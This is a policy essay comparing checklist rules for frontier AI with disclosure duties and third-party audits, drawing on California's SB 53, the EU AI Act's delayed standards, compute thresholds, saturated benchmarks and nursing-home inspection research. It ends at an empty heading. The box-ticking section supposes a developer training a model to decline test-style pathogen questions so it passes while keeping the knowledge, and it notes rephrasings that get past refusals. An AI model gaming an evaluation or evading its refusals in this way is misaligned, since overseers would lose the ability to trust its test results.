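# Checklist regulation of frontier AI, and the alternatives of disclosure rules and third-party audits

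## Kinds of safety rule, and what makes one a checklist

Governments have begun to write safety laws for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that match or exceed the most capable systems in existence. Legislators are concerned about large harms, such as cyberattacks with no human in charge, help with biological or chemical weapons, and a developer losing control of its model. Much of the argument is about how to word the requirements. A law can name the steps a company must take before it releases a model, or it can let the company choose the steps and require it to publish its own safety rules, report serious incidents and let independent auditors examine its work.

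California has moved towards disclosure rules. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from the largest models, and convened a group of experts to draft a new framework. SB 53, the law that followed in September 2025, is much narrower. A California Assembly committee's analysis described it as a very light-touch bill that relies on transparency to keep the developers of the most powerful models safe and accountable.

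These laws apply to few companies. California's SB 53 (2025, AGORA's copy) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and later modifications. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower compute threshold, 10^25 operations, for its category of riskier models. Compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and the right threshold changes as training methods improve, but it does pick out a small group. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) counted a handful of frontier companies and gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples.

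### Four kinds of rule

Schuett and colleagues describe a spectrum from specific rules to broad principles. They illustrate its two ends with a speed limit of 70 miles per hour and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. Both serve the same purpose, but drivers know in advance what the limit allows, and a camera can enforce it. The instruction requires drivers to judge the road and the weather, and a police officer may have to dispute their judgment afterwards.

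*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 National Academies study of safety regulation in dangerous industries, adapts a scheme by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese to classify rules more finely. It sorts them by whether they require an action or a result, and by whether they target one link in the chain of events that leads to harm or the harm as a whole.

A *prescriptive rule* requires a specific action at one link in the chain, such as installing a certain type of valve or inspecting equipment at a set interval. A checklist is a list of such rules. The US manual for microbiology laboratories, which Schuett and colleagues cite, is an example. It lists containment measures for each level of biological danger, down to where the handwashing sinks should go.

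An *outcome-based rule* sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. For example, a power station has to keep its sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit, but its engineers can change the fuel or clean the smoke to meet it.

A *management-based rule* requires a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan to address them and follow it. In many countries, for example, food processors must identify where contamination could enter their production line and decide what to do about it, but they can choose their own equipment. The National Academies point out that such a rule is still prescriptive in the everyday sense, because the firm cannot substitute something else for the planning.

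A *principle* is a broad duty whose meaning regulators and courts settle case by case. For example, the US Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, but does not list them.

Writers use these labels inconsistently. The National Academies found that people use "performance-based" for both outcome-based and management-based rules, and it placed "outcome-based" alongside general duties. Schuett and colleagues call nearly everything less specific than a rule a principle. For AI law, the distinction between a principle and a duty to plan is worth keeping, because a company under a duty to plan has to produce a document that others can hold it to, while a company under only a duty of care may have written nothing down.

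### One aim, written four ways

The table shows how different kinds of rule could be worded for the same aim, that an AI model should not help someone build a biological weapon. California's SB 53 counts expert-level help with such a weapon as a catastrophic risk if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The wordings in the table are invented, though the management-based one is close to SB 53.

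| Kind of rule | Possible wording | Who decides what is safe | What an inspector looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Before release, run the agency's 300-question test on pathogens. Do not release a model that answers more than 60 questions correctly. | The officials who choose the test and the pass mark | The test log and the score |
| Outcome-based | A released model must not make an untrained person measurably better at producing a dangerous pathogen than a search engine would. | Officials fix the result; the developer chooses how to reach it | Measurements of how much the model helps |
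| Management-based | Work out how your models could contribute to a biological weapon, set the level of capability at which you will add safeguards, publish the plan and follow it. | The developer, under headings that officials set | The plan, and records of whether staff followed it |
| Principle | Take reasonable care that your models do not help anyone build a biological weapon. | The developer at first, then a regulator or court | The developer's conduct as a whole, compared with what a careful developer would have done |

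The named test makes the inspector's job easy. The hard judgements were made in choosing the questions and the pass mark, and someone with no knowledge of biology can read a score. But the score depends a good deal on how the developer runs the test. Schuett and colleagues explain that better prompts, extra tools and further training can draw out much more of a model's ability, and that the best technique can differ from one model to the next. If officials specify the questions but not the technique, a developer can use a weak one and pass. If they also specify the technique, it will suit some models badly.

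(Strictly, a pass mark is a small result inside a prescribed step. The National Academies allow for such mixtures, and give the example of a rule under which workers must wear protective equipment that has passed a fire test. The AI example counts as prescriptive because the developer has to run this particular test, whatever better one it may have.)

The outcome-based wording comes closer to what legislators care about. A developer could comply by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, or watching for suspicious customers. But compliance is hard to measure. A power station can put a meter in its chimney, whereas finding out whether a model makes novices more capable requires trials in which some people have the model and others don't. Those trials must use tasks that only resemble the dangerous one, because it would be unsafe to have volunteers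 make a pathogen. The National Academies list this as a general weakness of outcome-based rules, since monitoring can be expensive or too unreliable to establish whether a firm has complied.

SB 53 is a real example of the management-based wording. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, the document that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover how the developer defines dangerous levels of capability, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, among other topics. The developer sets its own thresholds. An inspector can check whether the framework covers the required topics and whether staff did what it promises. But if the developer set its threshold for biological risk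 so high that no model would ever reach it, it is hard to see which part of the duty to plan that would breach.

A principle doesn't have this gap, because a court can find that a foolish threshold was careless. It also covers dangers that nobody thought to include in a test, and it can lead to precautions that no official ordered. The National Academies give the example of the signs that cleaners put out on wet floors because someone might slip and the building's owner would have to pay. This depends on fear of the consequences, and the same chapter gives reasons why a firm might not be afraid enough. Its managers may believe that the accident won't happen, and bankruptcy limits what it can lose. Penalties after the event are not acceptable as the only control where the harm could be catastrophic, as it clearly could be in a biological attack.

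Regulators tend to combine management-based rules with narrower ones aimed at particular sources of risk, according to a later chapter of the National Academies study. SB 53 combines a duty to plan with checklist items. A developer must state a new model's release date and the languages it supports, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Critics of checklists seem unlikely to object to stating a release date. The dispute is over prescriptive rules about the safety work itself, such as which tests to run and which safeguards to install.

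### Setting a standard and checking it

Each of the four kinds of rule above sets out what a developer has to do or achieve. Disclosure and audits let other people find out what the developer actually does, so they are not a fifth kind of rule.

The National Academies class audits and inspections as ways of enforcing rules. They treat a legal duty to disclose as a rule, and classify it by its purpose. It is prescriptive if it is meant only to inform consumers, and management-based if legislators want reporting to make a firm face its own part in a problem. Neither kind of duty specifies how safe the firm's product has to be.

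*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) describes a nearly pure disclosure rule, a national register of frontier models that Hadfield and two colleagues proposed in 2023. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computation and data went into a model, where the data came from, what tests they had run and what they knew of its capabilities and risks. They would not have to meet a safety standard or perform any particular test. A developer would comply fully by filing a complete and truthful entry, even if the entry revealed alarming risks. The government could then suspend the model's registration, which would stop companies from using it, but officials would have to decide for themselves how much danger was too much.

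Audits also depend on the standard being applied. In a third-party audit, an independent body with access to non-public information checks a developer's claims and assesses its systems or practices. If the standard is the 300-question test, the auditor confirms that the developer ran it properly and reported the true score. If it is a safety framework, the auditor compares what the company promised with what its staff did. If it is a duty of reasonable care, the auditor has to judge whether the care was reasonable, and two competent auditors could disagree.

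A legislature can pair audits with a checklist as easily as with a principle. If it chooses a checklist, the audit will have the same faults as the checklist. When a required test is outdated, a clean audit report shows only that the developer passed it.

The proposal to replace checklists with disclosure and audits therefore lacks a standard. In practice, its supporters usually use a principle or a duty to plan as the standard. Schuett and colleagues, for example, recommend that legislators begin mostly with broad principles, that regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply them, and that governments urgently build up their own expertise. The rules would probably become more detailed as good practice emerged.

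### Why the developers know more than the government

Anyone who writes a prescriptive rule has to know which step works. For frontier AI, the people who know this mostly work at the companies the rule would regulate.

Hadfield contrasts this with other complex technologies. A researcher or regulator can buy a car, take it apart, test it, and use published physics and engineering to predict how it will behave. Patents have required the inventors of many important technologies to disclose how those technologies work. But trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements protect the most advanced AI models, and university researchers cannot reproduce the largest of them to run their own experiments. Even the full technical details would not fully explain how a model behaves, because a learning process, not a programmer, produces its billions of internal steps. Nobody can yet read those steps as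 one reads ordinary software, so even the developers discover what a model can do partly by trying it.

However, they are better placed to try, because they employ many of the leading specialists and know from experience which techniques bring out the abilities of their own models. Schuett and colleagues note that the first nuclear power regulators, by contrast, knew more than the industry because the US military had developed the technology. Those regulators could therefore write detailed rules with some confidence.

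AI companies know much more than regulators about dangerous capabilities and how to test for them, but national security agencies know things about spies and state-backed hackers that many of the companies do not. Schuett and colleagues think regulators could use that knowledge to write fairly specific security requirements. They also think officials already know well enough what information to ask developers for.

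They also have commercial reasons to spend less on safety than the public would want, so their advice about how strict the rules should be is hard to rely on.

### The argument against checklists

The case for disclosure and audits over checklists comes down to three premises:

1. Detailed rules for frontier AI go out of date faster than governments can rewrite them.
2. Detailed rules invite box-ticking, in which a company meets the wording of a requirement without serving its purpose.
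3. Disclosure and audits suffer less from both problems.

If all three hold, legislators should write few prescriptive rules about safety work, let developers set out their own methods, and focus on finding out what those methods are and whether developers follow them.

Neither of the first two premises, that rules go out of date and that they encourage box-ticking, is enough to establish the conclusion. An outdated rule can still do more good than its replacement. The box-ticking objection starts from the observation that companies will do the minimum, which can support opposite policies. Schuett and colleagues note that if developers' interests diverge from the public's, one may conclude that developers will game detailed rules, so broad principles are safer. One may equally conclude that developers cannot be trusted to interpret broad principles, so they need detailed rules. Schuett and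 colleagues leave open which conclusion is right.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the comparison in the third premise. One reason to believe it is that judging a company's safety practice takes less knowledge than inventing one, so a regulator or auditor who could not have written the right rule may still recognise a poor plan. Schuett and colleagues rely on this and list it as an assumption. But a safety framework can also become outdated, and a company can treat a plan's required headings as boxes to tick. An auditor who depends on the company for access and fees may not challenge this. Whether disclosure and audits do better depends on what developers publish, what they leave out, and what auditors manage to see.

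## How written requirements fall behind AI development

Lawyers call the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, described it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), arguing that many laws assume technology is static and that the legislatures, agencies and courts that would have to update them were becoming slower. The claim that checklists for frontier AI go out of date faster than governments can rewrite them is a version of his argument.

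Legislating earlier doesn't solve the problem. David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem he described is called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, its course is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, which makes it hard to change.

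People who write about AI law disagree about whether it is worse to regulate too early or too late. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, think legislators are far more likely to err by acting too soon, because a bad statute creates habits and interests that keep it in place. They would leave most problems to the courts. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, also doubts that anyone knows enough yet to regulate AI comprehensively, but thinks waiting for visible effects is dangerous because a new training method could raise capabilities so suddenly that the evidence arrives too late to act on. Relying on courts also involves waiting, since they mostly act only after someone has suffered a loss.

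### From draft to enforcement in the EU

The European Union's AI Act shows where delays arise in setting written requirements. Some of its most demanding duties apply to high-risk systems, a category that includes software for sorting job applications, marking exams and assessing loan applicants.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | |
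| The Commission first requests technical standards | 2023 | About 2 years |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 4 months |
| The first of the standards comes out | July 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Original start of duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| New start for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |
| New start for high-risk systems built into products | August 2028 | 7 years 4 months |

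The European Commission's draft AI Act regulated AI systems mainly by what people used them for. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, before the legislators had finished, and they had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, which have no single use. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, takes this late addition as proof that nobody can foresee such shifts. According to Leicht, the new chapter soon fell behind too, because it relied on the amount of computation used in training and on duties before release, while developers were moving towards models that compute for longer when they answer and towards frequent updates.

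The Act entered into force 40 months after it was proposed, and the first high-risk duties will now start 40 months after that. Much of the second wait came from the technical standards, which are meant to spell out how a company can meet the Act's requirements for data, documentation, human oversight and robustness in high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system built to that standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Without a standard, each company has to work out for itself how much is enough to comply.

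Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards through a joint committee set up in 2021. Smith, in a newsletter on the delay, points out that the committee is one of the largest and most diverse in memory and has to reach consensus. The Commission had also asked for standards in areas where no state of the art existed. More staff or longer meetings would not have fixed this, because nobody had yet developed the good practice that the committee was supposed to write down.

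By October 2025 the standards were so late that CEN and CENELEC took emergency steps, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote, and any comments would wait for the next version. Even so, the target was the last quarter of 2026, after the high-risk duties were due to start.

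CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) covers the first standard to appear, on quality management. After publication, a standard still needs a further review. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each finished standard against the Act before giving it legal effect. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists the quality management standard as applicable from 14 October 2026.

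In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), standards, other specifications, guidance, national authorities and the arrangements for certifying systems were all late, and starting on time would have raised companies' costs more than was justified. The legislators gave stand-alone systems 16 more months and systems built into products 12. The postponement took eight months to pass and came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the duties would have started.

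Some systems will be exempt from the duties even after the new start dates. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the duties start, it can keep selling that design without meeting them until it makes a significant change to it. A recruitment tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could remain exempt for years.

This history supports only part of the pacing argument. The standards for recruitment software weren't ready, so AI did not overtake them. Politics mattered too. In the announcement carried by EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council presented the law as part of a campaign to make Europe more competitive by cutting administrative burdens, while Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat. And the duties on general-purpose models, the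 part of the Act closest to frontier safety, already applied when the Commission made its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). But turning broad requirements into specific steps held up the high-risk duties, and anyone writing a checklist has to do the same work.

### How far AI moves during the wait

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task, mostly in software, and calculates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth.

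Between 2019 and 2025, METR's measure doubled about every seven months. Recent estimates show faster growth. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using METR's figures for an 80 per cent success rate. Anthropic put it at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(n/d) while a requirement waits *n* months. Over an 18-month wait, task length grows about 23 times at the faster rate (4.5 doublings) and about 6 times at the slower rate (about 2.6 doublings).

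| Wait | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (extra time for high-risk systems in products) | 8 times | 3 times |
| 16 months (extra time for stand-alone high-risk systems) | 16 times | 5 times |
| 18 months (a round figure for a slow amendment) | 23 times | 6 times |
| 40 months (from the Act's entry into force to the first high-risk duties) | About 1,000 times | About 50 times |

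The last row shows how much the result depends on the chosen rate and is not a forecast. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The best models have reached that length, so METR can no longer tell with much confidence whether the trend is holding.

Task length doesn't measure risk. A model that can finish a four-hour programming job isn't twice as dangerous as one that can finish a two-hour job, because danger also depends on safeguards, on who has access, and on skills the tasks don't cover, such as guiding someone through laboratory work. The calculation also doesn't measure how much worse a rule has become. A duty to state a model's release date is as useful after five doublings as before, but requirements that depend on what models can do or how developers build them become outdated, because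 officials will end up applying them to models quite unlike the ones they had in mind.

### The compute threshold

A compute threshold is easy to write into a checklist. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26, according to a law firm's comparison on Mondaq. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training ends, when there is no finished model to test. For years it was also a fair guide to what a model could do, because models trained with more compute were generally more capable.

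More efficient training weakens the link between training computation and capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 a little over two years later. The state laws would not cover the second model, even though it would be just as capable.

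Training computation is also a less reliable measure of capability because developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question. California's total leaves out the computation a model uses to answer, so two models with the same training total can differ a good deal in what they can do for a user.

Ranking models by training compute can put a weaker model above a stronger one, even among a single company's products. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, reported in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had used less computation to train its new flagship, GPT-5, than to train GPT-4.5, a weaker model released less than six months earlier. OpenAI was getting better returns from extra training on a smaller model. The comparison rests on estimates because OpenAI doesn't publish these totals, and Epoch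 AI expected the next generation to use more computation again.

A threshold can also catch too many models. As companies spend more on training, models that are ordinary for their time pass a threshold that used to mark the frontier. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. The comparison on Mondaq cites unnamed analysts who project that about 30 models will pass the higher American threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. This matters less in the states than it seems, because their heaviest duties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

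Legislators could not correct both errors by changing the threshold. A higher threshold would exclude ordinary models but miss more of the efficient and capable ones, while a lower one would cover those along with many harmless models.

The EU has a partial remedy. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, a company can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities don't pose one. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. Officials can therefore use the threshold as a first filter and correct the results case by case, if they can judge capabilities well enough.

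### A test named in law

A law that names a capability test can still have this problem. Although the test measures what a model can do, the law depends on the test staying accurate and still separating strong models from weak ones.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024, after programmers had screened out faulty ones. It became a standard way to compare models. In February 2026, 18 months later, OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder described the audit behind that decision in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems or a sixth of the whole set, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. Leading models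 had also seen some of the problems during training, which inflated their scores even as the flawed checks lowered them.

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, became outdated even faster. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and the tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart.

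If legislators had written the Tier 4 test into law in July 2025 and given developers 18 months to prepare, the requirement would take effect in January 2027, four months after the test stopped being informative.

The damage from an outdated test depends on how the law uses the score. On a saturated test, all leading models score near the top. If a high score triggers extra safeguards, they will apply to all of these models, which errs on the side of caution. A test that wrongly rejects good answers is more dangerous, because a capable model could score too low to trigger the safeguards. Saturation is worse when the test measures how well the safeguards work. A model that refuses every harmful request on an old list would pass even if users had since found wordings that get past its refusals.

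These two benchmarks are also extreme examples, because researchers design such tests to be difficult for the models available at the time. If progress continues, scores will inevitably approach the maximum. A test for a fixed danger would stay useful for longer. If officials tested whether a model could guide a novice through a particular hazardous procedure, the result would still matter even after every model could do it.

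A law that names one version of a test also makes that version's errors part of the law. If the law instead refers to whatever version is current, the organisation that maintains the test can correct the errors, but it can also change who complies without any vote.

### Ways to update a rule

Legislatures know that rules age, and they have several ways to allow for it. The most direct is to let an agency change the details. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when this is necessary to keep it in line with the state of the art, and names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. It would do so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. After the Commission has notified it, Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Six months is one and a half doublings at the faster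 rate, or growth of about 3 times, against 23 times for an 18-month wait. (Drafting and consultation come on top.)

The Commission has the power to change the threshold, but as of April 2026, Bertuzzi reported, it had not committed to a new one, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), relying on press reports of an internal note, had listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi saw a conflict between keeping the rules adaptable and keeping them predictable. A company that plans a training run months ahead wants to know which rules will apply when the run finishes, and every revision makes that harder.

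Review dates are a gentler method, and officials can easily let them pass without changing anything. Schrepel examined eight recent EU digital laws and found that reviews, where the laws required them, typically came every three to five years. Six of the laws used phrases such as "where appropriate" that made the reviews optional in practice. The AI Act has a yearly review of its prohibited and high-risk categories, but the Commission doesn't have to propose changes afterwards, and no other body can start the process. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can change them.

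Dickinson and Frazier favour two stronger devices when legislators insist on acting: sunset clauses and sunrise clauses. Under a sunset clause, a rule expires unless the legislature renews it, so its supporters have to produce evidence that it works, but a useful safety rule could lapse because a divided legislature failed to vote. A sunrise clause delays a rule until some condition holds, such as an agency having the expertise to enforce it.

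The Commission's Omnibus proposal included something close to a sunrise clause, which linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. Parliament and the Council replaced the link with fixed dates. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that this gives businesses more certainty but leaves the deadlines in place even if the standards are late again. The link would have avoided that problem but risked an open-ended delay if the standards bodies never finished. Illinois also chose a fixed date, delaying its audit duty until 2028.

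Legislators can move faster when they agree. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban was not in the Commission's November 2025 proposal, yet it applies from December 2026. Companies whose systems could foreseeably be misused in this way must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble gives filters and training models to refuse as examples, and under it, adequacy depends partly on the state of the art. The requirement can therefore become stricter as practice improves, without an amendment. As with any principle, though, inspectors have to judge whether a company has done enough, which is harder than checking for a specific measure.

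### Which requirements age

Requirements age quickly when they depend on something that AI research is changing, such as how much capability developers get from a given amount of computation or how well models do on a set of questions. Requirements to use a particular safeguard have the same weakness, since it may not suit the next kind of model. Rules about a company's conduct last longer. A deadline for reporting an accident, for example, doesn't depend on how the model works. Leicht lists transparency, reporting, whistleblower protection, security protocols and outside evaluation among the policies that would make sense however the technology develops, but thinks they fall well short of what the problem requires.

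Some of the duties that go out of date slowly are quite detailed. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can access them, and running a programme against theft by insiders. Legislators could turn each of these into a prescriptive rule. The rules would still make sense for a very different kind of model, because their purpose is to protect a valuable file from theft. They also draw on knowledge that governments have, as Schuett and colleagues pointed out about security in general.

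Some items on a security checklist go out of date faster than others. An instruction to keep few copies of a model could last for decades, but one that requires a certain encryption product could fail as soon as someone found a flaw in it. AI models are themselves getting better at finding such flaws.

Broad rules can fall behind AI development as well as detailed ones. The draft AI Act was built around sorting systems by their use, an approach that stopped fitting when general-purpose models arrived. Schrepel recommends keeping basic protections in the main statute and moving technical thresholds into instruments that officials can change more quickly. Under this approach, a statute could require developers to limit access to model weights and to test for dangerous capabilities, while an agency chose the compute threshold and the tests. The agency would need staff who could tell when a test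 had stopped working, and most people with that expertise work for the developers.

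## Box-ticking, and when detailed rules are still the better choice

A prescriptive rule can be up to date and still do little for safety. Legislators usually want fewer accidents, but they require a test, a form or a valve because an inspector can check those more easily than safety itself. Box-ticking starts when a firm works to meet the requirement and forgets its purpose.

Schuett and colleagues give the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example. Regulators measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory, and Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised the test and turned up the pollution controls while it lasted. The cars emitted far more on the road. Volkswagen broke the law, but a firm can get much the same result legally. Suppose a rule barred developers from releasing any model that answers more than 60 of 300 questions on pathogens correctly. A developer could meet it,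 without lying to the inspector, by training its model to decline questions phrased like the ones in the test. The score would drop below 60, but the model would still contain the same information, and a user who worded the request differently might still get an answer.

A checklist also steers attention away from whatever its authors left out. American nuclear regulation before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was detailed and costly to follow. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that regulators and the industry had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe and had neglected smaller failures. The reactor core partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. (New York City's law on audits of hiring software has a gap of this kind, since it requires comparisons by sex, race and ethnicity but not by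 age or disability.)

Prescriptive rules can also hold back better methods. Developers came to rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to make models refuse harmful requests. Schuett and colleagues report that by 2024, research suggested that changing how a model internally represents harmful behaviour might work better. A law that required the older method would have forced developers to keep using it and given them less reason to look for a replacement.

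### Inspecting nursing homes with 31 standards or a thousand rules

*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared nursing-home inspection in Australia and the United States and concluded that inspectors applied vague rules more consistently than precise ones, although one would expect the reverse.

After a series of scandals, Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes in 1987, negotiated by governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups. One required a homelike environment, and another required staff to respect residents' dignity. American regulators had spent about 25 years splitting broad standards into narrower ones, and by 1986 they had more than 500 federal standards. A reform cut the number to 357, but a law passed in 1987 added many more. Most American inspectors were checking over a thousand federal and state standards in total. Braithwaite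 and Braithwaite assumed at first that nobody could apply the Australian standards consistently, and were embarrassed to describe them to American officials.

They tested this in 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. An experienced nurse inspected each home during the official team's visit, without discussing the standards with the team. Both sides then rated the home on all 31 standards as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The reliability coefficient for the total scores was 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement, and it rose to 0.96 after the two sides compared notes. Before comparing notes, they had given 88 per cent of the homes the same rating on the homelike environment. On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half the ratings were "met", so easy passes don't explain the agreement.

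For the United States, they relied on three earlier studies.

| Place | Homes | How the inspections ran | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 50 | Official team and independent nurse at the same time | 0.93 on total scores |
| Wisconsin | 20 | Federal team about a month after the state team | Both teams cited 8% of all the violations found |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | Two teams at the same time | Both teams cited 58% of all the violations found |
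| Tennessee | 21 | Second team after a one-day gap | The second team cited 25% of the rules that the first had cited |

The low American figures measure something different from the Australian one. The Australian coefficient compares total scores, while the American percentages count only violations and depend on whether both teams cited the same one. Suppose two teams check 500 rules and each cites 10, of which 5 are the same. They agree on 490 of the 500 rules, or 98 per cent, but of the 15 rules that at least one team cited, both cited only 5, or 33 per cent. So the gap between 0.93 and 8 per cent doesn't show how much more consistent the Australians were.

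Better evidence comes from within the United States, where researchers in Wisconsin had pairs of professionals rate the quality of care in nine homes on just 11 criteria. Here too, a short list produced fairly consistent judgements, with a coefficient of 0.78 for agreement within pairs. The ratings had no statistically significant relation to the number of violations that government inspectors had last cited in the same homes, so the inspectors' long list seems to have been measuring something other than care.

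The researchers watched 103 inspections in the two countries, and their explanation is that nobody can keep a thousand rules in mind. American inspectors forgot some rules completely and used a small share of the rest repeatedly. Once a team had agreed on the violations, its leader usually marked every other rule as met without reading it. One team found food problems so serious that it wanted to leave them to a dietician, so it marked all the dietary rules as met. The dietician came two weeks later and found a great many violations.

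Legislators had added rules partly to limit inspectors' discretion, but the extra rules gave inspectors more of it. An inspector could cite one problem under any of several rules, and could choose a rule that made it a repeat offence or one with no real consequences. An Australian team had only 31 standards, so it could discuss each in turn, list the evidence for and against, and explain its ratings to the home's managers.

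Nursing home managers in the United States learned to satisfy the procedures. If inspectors counted how many residents took part in activities, staff could wheel sleeping residents into the room. "You can achieve paper compliance without real compliance," one administrator said. Some of the experts who designed inspections also put the procedure ahead of its purpose. In a New York trial, the procedure required inspectors to assess a pressure sore from the patient's chart. One inspector watched the care and found that the sore was getting worse, but the evaluators classed this as an error because she had done more than the instructions required. A later book, *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite and colleagues, 2007), calls this "ritualism", which means going through the approved motions without caring about the goal.

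Braithwaite and Braithwaite admit that their main claim "may simply not be true", because all the studies were small and had design flaws. They also suspect that inspectors in different Australian states applied the standards differently. Two inspectors can also agree because both have missed the same thing. The detailed American procedure was better at finding a specific, hidden danger. Inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found errors in 10 per cent of cases or more, a problem that Australian inspections consistently missed.

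The 1995 comparison measured whether inspectors agreed, so it does not support the Star Tribune's report, in an article on Philip Howard's book *The Rule of Nobody*, that Australian homes improved measurably once staff no longer had to follow checklists. Broad standards also did not end poor care in Australia. Sheehy (2019), in *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*, reported that 45 of the 72 homes run by Bupa, the country's largest operator, had failed health and safety standards. But Australia had reformed its system since 1987, so those failures are weak evidence about the original 31 standards.

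I would expect the lesson about long lists to carry over to AI better than the lesson about broad standards.

In Australia, 93 per cent of directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards, and inspectors who disagreed about privacy or food could ask the residents. Frontier AI has no shared understanding of standards like this, and an auditor cannot ask the people a model might harm whether its safeguards are adequate.

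### When a rule pays for itself

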